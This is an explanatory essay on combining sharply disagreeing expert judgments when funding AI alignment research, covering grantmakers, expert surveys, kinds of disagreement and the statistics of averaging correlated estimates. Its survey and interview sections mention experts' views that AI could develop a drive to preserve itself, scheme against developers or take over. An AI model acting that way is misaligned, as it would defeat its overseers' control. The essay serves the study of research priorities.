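# How to combine sharply disagreeing expert judgments when funding AI alignment research

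## What has to be decided, and who decides it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Training a system to do well on everything its developers can measure does not guarantee that it shares their aims. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical research from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gives that risk as its reason for funding the work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the field's aim a little more broadly, as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

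Much alignment research depends on grants, and a funder with a fixed budget has to decide which projects to pay for. The funder can ask experts, but one well-informed expert may rate a project as vital while another rates it as close to worthless. The funder often knows less than either of them, and still has to turn their conflicting judgments into one decision about how to divide the money.

Experts disagree mostly about research directions, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would reduce risk. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, covered 21 research areas, with a star on the staff's favorites and a dagger on topics that would face a high bar. Four directions show the range. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Interpretability examines the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches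 its answers. Mathematical theory looks for arguments, ideally proofs, that a way of building AI will produce a system that behaves as intended. Oversight of AI by AI uses some systems to check the work of others, because people cannot check all of it themselves. The stars and daggers were also expert judgments, and Open Philanthropy called the guide "opinionated" and invited feedback on its priorities.

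### Why no price or quick test settles it

Investors can judge a better battery by its sales, but nobody can sell a lower chance that some future AI system escapes human control, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. Markets do pay for some alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. But what a company will pay depends on how useful the research is to its business, which may be a poor guide to how much danger the research removes.

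Quick tests are also limited because the systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not hold up on later ones. A technique could pass every available check and still fail on a system that can recognize the check. Success is also hard to identify, since the absence of a disaster could mean that the research worked or that there was never much danger. So funders are left with proxies such as publications, citations and the team's reputation. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets donors draw on the judgments of grant evaluators, very few proxies reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and even fewer are hard to game.

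Experts may still disagree after years of results. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) praised researchers who had taken risks on ambitious directions that did not work out, and complained that jobs and funding favor safer work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because the people who did it could have worked on something else. In the same reply, he was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious, largely theoretical agenda. Anthropic still funds interpretability. One forum comment is weak evidence of how common Shlegeris's view is, but he was judging past work whose results were already available, and those results had not produced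 agreement.

### Who decides in late 2026

An evaluator is a person whose judgment guides how a funder spends its money, and there are few of them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. In March 2026 they were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year.

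The largest share of funding passes through Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing in and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover more than alignment research in the strict sense, but no other grantmaker in the field publishes sums close to them.

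Coefficient Giving has also changed how it decides, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The organization argues for speed because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and grantees need time to hire and plan, which makes a dollar today worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It also says staff time is its main constraint. These reasons are reasonable, but the process means that two people's agreement can be enough to move a very large sum, even if other experts would have disagreed.

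The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, works on a smaller scale and consults more people. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million on the advice of twelve evaluators, whose separate judgments it combines through a procedure called the S-process. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. For 2026 the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million, with announcements through the fall.

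Other grantmakers supplement these two. The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small projects and takes applications all year, according to *Funding*, an online directory of AI safety funders. It also lists a Schmidt Sciences program with grants of up to $5 million, and Manifund, which gives chosen individuals budgets to grant at their discretion. Britain has gone furthest among governments toward a dedicated program. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since announced its first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million. The project combines public and company money from partners that include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

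AI companies do much of their alignment research themselves. They give outsiders much less through open calls than philanthropies do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported just over $5 million for 11 grantees from a fund backed by several leading developers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's model-training service.

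Company shares may matter far more than company grants. As recently as October 2025, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Since then, AI companies' valuations have created a new class of donor. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If stockholders approve, Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global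 philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

No one knows how much of this money will reach alignment research. Pollard cites an estimate of at least $37 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects a similar amount, about $40 billion, if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Both figures cover giving to every cause, including global health and animal welfare. Anthropic's example of a use for its fund is helping workers displaced by AI, and its safety research will stay inside the company. Even so, 1% of the lower estimate would be $370 million a year, more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

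The money could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), a co-founder of Manifund, listed questions put to an AI safety strategy summit in October and published in November with comments from about five people. Chen first asked how likely a crash was, such as an 80% fall in the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue within two years. One commenter got 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen then asked how exposed safety funding is to such a fall, and suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, are both heavily exposed to AI, as the new donors obviously are. Another commenter thought this might be fine, because safety funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled. Even if that is right, a grantee with three years of salaries to pay would still be in trouble. A funder dividing a budget now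 has to allow for the next one being several times larger or a fraction of the size.

### The Resolution grant

A grant to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and theoretically grounded experiments, shows how much can depend on one funding decision. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the organization was founded in June 2026 and that its funding was announced in the second week of July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and money from Anthropic's listing as possibilities.

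For comparison, $160 million is about 95% of what Coefficient Giving committed to this field in 2024. It is more than four and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in 2025 on the advice of twelve people. It is also more than two other large awards recommended by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers combined: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

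Resolution argues that frontier models can now make nontrivial progress on alignment theory, and that the companies building superintelligence are moving too fast for research at academic speed to keep up. An evaluator who accepts both claims will probably consider the grant a bargain, while one who thinks theory will never reveal much about real neural networks will think a year's budget for the field is going to the wrong people. The conditions on the last $52 million don't settle this disagreement, because they concern whether Resolution can use the money, not whether its research reduces risk. Resolution would also count finding out why alignment is hard as progress, which is a sensible research goal but makes failure difficult for outsiders to recognize.

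### Estimating, choosing and dividing

An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns several people's judgments into one decision or one division of a budget. Majority vote is one example, and following the most senior person's recommendation is another. People who argue about "combining expert opinion" often have different tasks in mind, so it helps to specify what the rule should produce before comparing rules.

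Sometimes the task is to estimate a fact, such as whether a certain monitoring method will catch at least nine in ten sabotage attempts by the models of 2028. Nobody knows yet, but the question has an answer, and in time it will be clear which expert was closer.

Choosing projects takes more than facts of that kind. Suppose two evaluators agree that a theory project has a 5% chance of success and an evaluations project a 60% chance, and that success in evaluations would be worth 5 units of good. Both then put the expected value of the evaluations project at 0.6 × 5 = 3. One thinks success in theory would be worth 100 units, which gives that project an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The other thinks it would be worth 20 units, which gives 0.05 × 20 = 1. They will fund different projects even though they agree on both probabilities. They may value theory differently because they expect AI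 to develop differently, or because they disagree about which outcomes matter, a disagreement that no future event will settle.

Dividing a budget also requires judging how much to give each project. A project's marginal value is the good done by the next dollar it receives. This usually falls as the project gets more money, because the best hires and the most promising experiments come first. Economists call this diminishing returns. If V(x) is the total good a project does with x dollars, its marginal value is the slope V′(x), which falls as x grows when returns are diminishing.

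Suppose an established lab's first, second and third million dollars would do 10, 6 and 2 units of good, and a new group's would do 7, 5 and 4. A funder with $3 million would do 18 units of good by giving it all to the lab and 16 by giving it all to the group, but 23 by giving $2 million to the lab and $1 million to the group. In general, each successive dollar should go to the project where it would do the most good at that point, which depends partly on other funders' plans. If Coefficient Giving has already given the lab its first $2 million, the next million there would do only 2 units of good, so a smaller donor should start with the new group, whose first million would do 7.

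Even with a reliable estimate, the funder may still have to choose which projects to fund, and agreeing on a list of projects doesn't settle how much each should get.

### Three evaluators and $3 million

An invented example shows how aggregation rules differ. A funder has $3 million and asks three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Cho, to score four projects, one from each of the directions above, on a scale from 0 to 10.

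| Project | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Theory | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Oversight | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Each evaluator has a favorite that the other two rate at 3 or lower. Evaluations is the only project on which all three agree, and it is everyone's second choice. The sharpest split is over Theory, which Ben gives the highest possible score and Ana and Cho each give a 1. The scores can't show whether Ben is simply an enthusiast or understands something about the project that the others have missed, in which case it may be the best use of the money on the list.

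The scores leave out other things the funder would like to know. Ben awards 21 points in total and Ana and Cho 18 each, which could mean that Ben thinks more highly of the field or just that he scores more generously. The funder can't tell from Ana's 9 for Interpretability whether she would be as willing to put the third million there as the first. The three 6s for Evaluations are good evidence that the project is decent if the experts looked into it separately, but little more than one opinion if they all read the same favorable write-up.

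## What do alignment experts disagree about, and how sharply?

The closest real counterpart to Ana, Ben and Cho's scores is a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists which technical research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI (*Expert Survey*, 2025). They invited 515 people, and 53 answered. Unlike overviews of the field such as the Singapore Consensus, *Expert Survey* ranks the research it lists, which covers security and reliability as well as alignment.

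### A ranking built on a handful of ratings

O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas inside them, but could skip any they did not know well. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" score was its mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating, with a maximum of 25.

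| Rank and research area | Promise | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2. Testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3. Testing models for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4. Watching over what AI agents do | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
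| 5. Testing models' hacking abilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6. Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |

Practical testing and monitoring dominate the top of the ranking, and the mathematical theory of deep learning is at the bottom. But the 546 assessments average only 5.2 for each of the 105 areas. The researchers dropped 29 areas from the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on either question, so a funder can't infer anything about an area's value from its absence. The dropped areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

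The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all 5s. If one of the three raters had chosen 3, the mean importance rating would have been 4.33, the promise score would have been 18.42, and the area would have ranked sixth. The area now in sixth place has 16 raters, so one person's rating affects its score much less. O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional", which seems right for the broad pattern but too strong for the exact order.

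Because people chose their own categories in the survey, someone who considers theory a dead end probably didn't choose theory. The disagreements in the survey are therefore mostly among people who thought a subject worth their time, and the split across the whole field could easily be wider.

### What a funder loses by reading only the means

O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance of the ratings for the areas with the most and least agreement. Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of ratings. It is 0 if everyone gives the same rating, and a little over 4 if six people answer 1 and six answer 5. The first five areas below had the highest variance, averaged over the two questions. The last area, included for comparison, had one of the five lowest.

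| Research area | Importance: mean | Variance | Tractability: mean | Variance | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 2.63 | 3.33 | 2.97 | 45 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 60 |
| Datacenter security | 4.14 | 2.14 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 34 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 3.60 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 62 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 3.57 | 1.95 | 3.57 | 1.95 | 48 |
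| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 0.44 | 4.20 | 0.46 | 14 |

The two most disputed areas both fall under directions from the opening example. Verifiable architectures are part of theory, and feature and circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability, is part of interpretability.

The individual ratings for the importance of verifiable architectures are not public, but only two sets of twelve whole-number ratings fit the published mean of 3.92 and variance of 2.63: seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s, or eight 5s, three 2s and one 1. In both sets, none of the twelve specialists gave the area a 3 and at most two gave it a 4, although the mean alone suggests a panel that finds it fairly important.

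For evaluation methodology, only one set of 14 ratings fits: four 5s, eight 4s and two 3s. Evaluation methodology therefore has the higher mean even though only 4 of 14 people gave it a 5, while at least 7 of 12 gave a 5 to the other area. A funder looking for a safe choice would read those ratings quite differently from one looking for a possible breakthrough, but both would favor evaluation methodology if they compared only the means.

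Multiplying the mean ratings for importance and tractability can also give two research areas the same promise score for different reasons. Access control, which protects a model from theft and tampering, and verifiable architectures both score 13.06. Access control's four raters gave it three 5s and a 4 for importance but an average of only 2.75 for tractability. They think the problem matters but doubt that $10 million would buy much progress on it. The tractability ratings for verifiable architectures must have been five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Access control may need only a bigger grant, but the funder should find out why the specialists disagree about verifiable architectures before making any decision on that area.

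### How far the answer depends on whom one asks

The 53 respondents were specialists in the research they rated. AI researchers in general disagree about a more basic question, whether the danger is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.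 However, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Field's "clusters" link beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, so they show which beliefs tend to go together, not that people fall into two camps with few in between. Most of the average answers lie near the middle of the scale.

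Field suspects that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources.) But familiarity with the term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, and opinions hardly changed. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

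A much larger survey ranks alignment lower among researchers' concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024. When asked what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. The corrective is weaker than it looks, because a person can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about misinformation. In an earlier survey that Field cites, roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, and the same people could have given both sets of answers.

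O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao and others that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that fits neither of Field's clusters very well.

People who work on AI safety disagree too. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential security in 2026. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Only 15% included technical safety research when asked to name up to three subfields that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people from a cluster of opinion that represents perhaps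 30% of thinking on the subject. If that is right, even the range from 5% to 95% may understate how divided the field is.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Funders can respond better to a disagreement if they know what it is about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the differences found in 7,477 pairwise comparisons from the debate over existential risk. Of these, 37% were about causal models (what would lead to what), 25% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, 16% about values and 3% about definitions. For dividing a research budget, it is more useful to sort disagreements by how they would affect grants, which gives five kinds.

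Many of the named examples below come from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and some of them have probably changed their minds since. McLean could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose pessimistic views several of the 17 criticized.

#### How AI will develop

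Seven of the 17 expected the first human-level AI to resemble an improved language model, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan pointed out that many people had once expected general intelligence to grow out of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, and might be making the same mistake now. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from near normality to superhuman systems running out of control in under a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Research that improves by testing each new generation of models needs that longer period, so if the transition is as fast as Krueger found plausible, most of the useful work has to be finished before it begins.

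*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discuss AI improving itself, while academics are systematically skeptical of the idea. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, spending preferences differed with forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less. These differences partly cancelled out in the average answer, which was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

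Two of McLean's seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely those models were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can yet study the systems that might replace them. A crux is a question whose answer would change what one of the disagreeing parties would fund, so the form of future AI is not a crux for these two.

#### Which failure is likeliest

The standard story in McLean's interviews was that a misaligned AI system would take over. Adam Gleave found it credible because even an AI about as capable as Gleave could run a thousand copies of itself. Alex Turner thought the story's assumptions had failed because language models turned out to be good at interpreting what people mean. Turner expected any AI takeover to happen because a person had asked for it. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at around 1% and that of a permanent, extreme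 concentration of wealth and power at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once these relied on AI systems that could not follow social and legal rules.

In a comment on the 2026 leaders' survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. An evaluator who agrees with him has strong reason to fund methods that detect and contain scheming models. One who agrees with Turner would rather keep capable models away from people who would misuse them, and one who agrees with Belrose might even support releasing models openly, which many others consider dangerous.

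#### Whether a method can work

People who fear the same failure can still disagree about how to prevent it. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction in McLean's interviews, with six people in favor, but two were against it. Evan Hubinger considered it essential because he thought no other method could completely rule out that a model is deceiving its developers. Neel Nanda called it "big if true", which emphasizes the large payoff but leaves its probability open. Later results have complicated the case for interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report from Google DeepMind, where Nanda works, with negative results for sparse autoencoders. These are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The team gave this work a lower priority.

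An evaluator can also doubt every method. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will cause human extinction. An evaluator who agrees would give low scores to most of the projects that other evaluators argue over.

#### What matters morally

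Filan described to McLean a future in which AIs run the economy and leave humans Australia as something like a wildlife preserve. Even if nobody died, this could count as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which many of McLean's interviewees used, because humanity would have lost its long-term potential. But one of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 wrote that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Someone who holds that view and someone who uses Ord's definition could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing such an outcome.

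Researchers also disagree about the moral status of animals and digital minds. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 that included Scott Alexander, Oscar Horta and Jeff Sebo. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that the panel split most widely on whether preventing suffering on a vast scale is worth more at the margin than preventing extinction and similar catastrophes. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel's answers had a standard deviation of 3.2. The panel leaned toward yes, at +1.2, while the much larger group that answered online leaned toward no, at −1.2. Howie Lempel objected that about half the panel specialized in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and the version he commented on now states that most panel members focus on suffering risks. The panel's average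 therefore mainly reflects whom CaML invited, but its members still disagreed sharply. More data could change some of these votes, but not those that depend on how much suffering should count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes between empirical and normative disagreement.

#### Whether the research speeds up dangerous capabilities

Knowing how a model works can help people both control it and build a stronger one. McLean began the interviews worried that general AI research would give society less time to prepare, but ended them persuaded that more understanding is good on average. Cotra had argued that work is harmful if it adds power without adding understanding or control, but that research that greatly improves understanding is worth doing even if it speeds up progress. Richard Ngo distinguished engineering, which makes systems as powerful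 as possible as fast as possible, from science, which helps people predict what the next model will do.

One respondent raised the same objection to the area that ranked first in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, fearing that research on how abilities emerge with scale would advance dangerous capabilities enough to offset its safety benefits. The survey's lowest rating, 1, means strong disagreement that the work would help, so a rater who thinks a project is harmful gives it the same score as one who thinks it is useless. The difference is large for a funder, because a grant to a harmful project does damage instead of merely being wasted.

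### Noise, generosity or worldview?

Some of the spread in any set of ratings has nothing to do with these disagreements. A tired evaluator might give a 3 on Monday to a proposal that would have earned a 5 on Thursday. It helps to think of a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = q + g + v + e

Here q is how highly all evaluators rate the project on average, g is how generous this evaluator is in general, v is the evaluator's stable view of this project or its research direction, and e is random error. If each evaluator rates the project once, the funder sees only the sum of these terms. A gap between two evaluators could come from g, v or e, and each calls for a different response. Collecting more ratings would reduce the effect of random error, and adjusting for each evaluator's average rating would correct for generosity, but neither would remove a difference in worldview.

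A funder can isolate the error by asking the same person to rate the same project twice. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels q, g and v and leaves the difference between two errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of that difference is twice the variance of a single error. For example, the importance ratings for verifiable architectures have a variance of 2.63. If the same twelve people rated the area again three months later and the changes in their answers had a variance of 0.6, noise would account for half of that, 0.3, or about 11% of the original variance. Nearly all of the disagreement would then be stable. If the changes had a variance of 4, noise would account for 2 of the 2.63, which is most of the apparent disagreement.

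The test can understate noise, because people who remember giving a 5 may repeat it for consistency, and it can overstate noise when people have changed their minds after learning something in the meantime. A funder can reduce the memory problem by mixing the old proposals with new ones.

Clustered ratings, in which each evaluator scores several projects from each research direction, help distinguish an evaluator's generosity from their worldview. Suppose Ben scores three theory projects 10, 9 and 9 and three evaluations projects 6, 5 and 6, while Ana gives the theory projects 1, 2 and 1 and the evaluations projects 6, 6 and 7. Ben isn't generous across the board, and random error is unlikely to favor theory three times in a row, so his high theory scores probably reflect his worldview. If he had scored the theory projects 10, 3 and 5, the 10 would more likely reflect that particular project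 or a passing enthusiasm, and a second rating could help tell which.

Existing surveys contain some evidence of this kind. Field's respondents tended to answer separate statements consistently, which independent random errors can't explain. Field also worded some statements in favor of safety concerns and others against them, so a habit of agreeing with everything probably doesn't explain the consistency either.

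In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents saw every area in a category they had chosen, so largely the same seven or eight people must have rated the interpretability areas. They differed widely on the importance of feature and circuit analysis (variance 2.95) and of interpretability's foundations (2.55), but much less on testing and applying interpretability methods (0.55). Careless raters, or raters with very different ideas of what a 4 means, should have disagreed on all three. These specialists seem instead to agree that someone should check whether the methods work and disagree about the theory behind them. With so few people this is only a hint, but O'Brien and colleagues could check whether the same individuals gave the low ratings in both disputed areas.

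Neither method detects when people understand a question differently. In the comments on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, one reader explained that some answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions, and another had changed an answer a good deal after learning what the pollsters meant. In the leaders' survey, some respondents may have taken "more resources" to mean a larger total, and others a larger share of a fixed total. Even the name of the field is ambiguous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use it for competing ideals, including preventing a takeover and getting AI to behave judiciously in society. Someone who misreads a question the same way twice will give the same answer twice, and a funder who sees only the ratings can't tell that misreading from a worldview.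 Asking for a sentence of explanation with each score makes the misreading much easier to notice.

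## When does averaging expert estimates improve them?

Once a funder has corrected for generosity and misread questions, the simplest way to combine the remaining estimates is to average them. This helps because experts make different mistakes. Suppose a monitoring method will catch 80% of sabotage attempts, and Ana predicts 60% while Ben predicts 90%. Ana is 20 points too low and Ben is 10 points too high, but their average of 75% is only 5 points too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, uses Larrick and Soll's term "bracketing" for when the truth lies between two estimates. If Ana had predicted 85% and Ben 95%, their average would have been 10 points too high, the same as the average of their separate errors (5 and 15).

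A 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk produced examples of averaging both helping and failing. It collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the first 38 questions with known answers, found that the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Averaging those figures gives about 5%, and no other weighting would have come close to the right answer because both groups' estimates were far too low.

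### Ten experts can be worth fewer than two

To see how much averaging can achieve, treat each expert's estimate as the truth plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero, and each has variance σ². The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the experts always make the same mistake. The sum of n errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because each expert contributes σ² and each ordered pair of experts contributes ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

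variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average is σ²/n, so averaging ten experts reduces the variance to a tenth of a single expert's. If ρ = 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.55σ². Averaging m independent experts would give a variance of σ²/m, so these ten reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent experts would.

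Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For example, n experts whose errors all have pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
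| 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, a panel is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand experts are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Averaging also doesn't reduce any bias that the whole panel shares.

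Correlations as high as those in the bottom rows occur in practice. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a survey, begun in 1968, of professional forecasters of the US economy. The forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five forecasters reduced the mean squared error by 15.9% for growth and 33.6% for inflation. Averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5% and 39.2%, so the last ten forecasters added little.

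Estimating ρ for alignment experts in this way requires many questions whose answers are known. Evidence from other fields is a rough guide, but some of it measures correlations between experts' judgments rather than between their errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled why experts' judgments resemble one another and cited correlations between judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Two excellent doctors will often agree because both are usually right, so a high correlation between judgments doesn't by itself mean that a second opinion is worthless.

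### When several experts repeat one opinion

Broomell and Budescu quote earlier work that attributes the overlap to shared data, similar training and open discussion within a field. All three are likely in a field as small as AI safety. A small community also makes it easy for evaluators to defer, acting on another person's judgment instead of their own assessment. Deference can be sensible for a busy evaluator, but it can make the panel's average less useful to a funder.

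Suppose ten evaluators estimate the chance that a research direction will succeed. Five have no time to study it and repeat the figure given by a sixth, a respected researcher, while the other four work independently. The plain average gives the researcher's opinion a weight of 60% and each independent evaluator's 10%. Of the 45 pairs of evaluators, 15 have perfectly correlated errors and 30 have uncorrelated ones, so the mean correlation is 1/3 and the panel is equivalent to 10/(1 + 9/3) = 2.5 independent experts. A funder who knew who had copied whom could count the shared figure once and have five independent estimates. The researcher should get six times as much weight as each of the others only if the researcher's error variance is a sixth of theirs.

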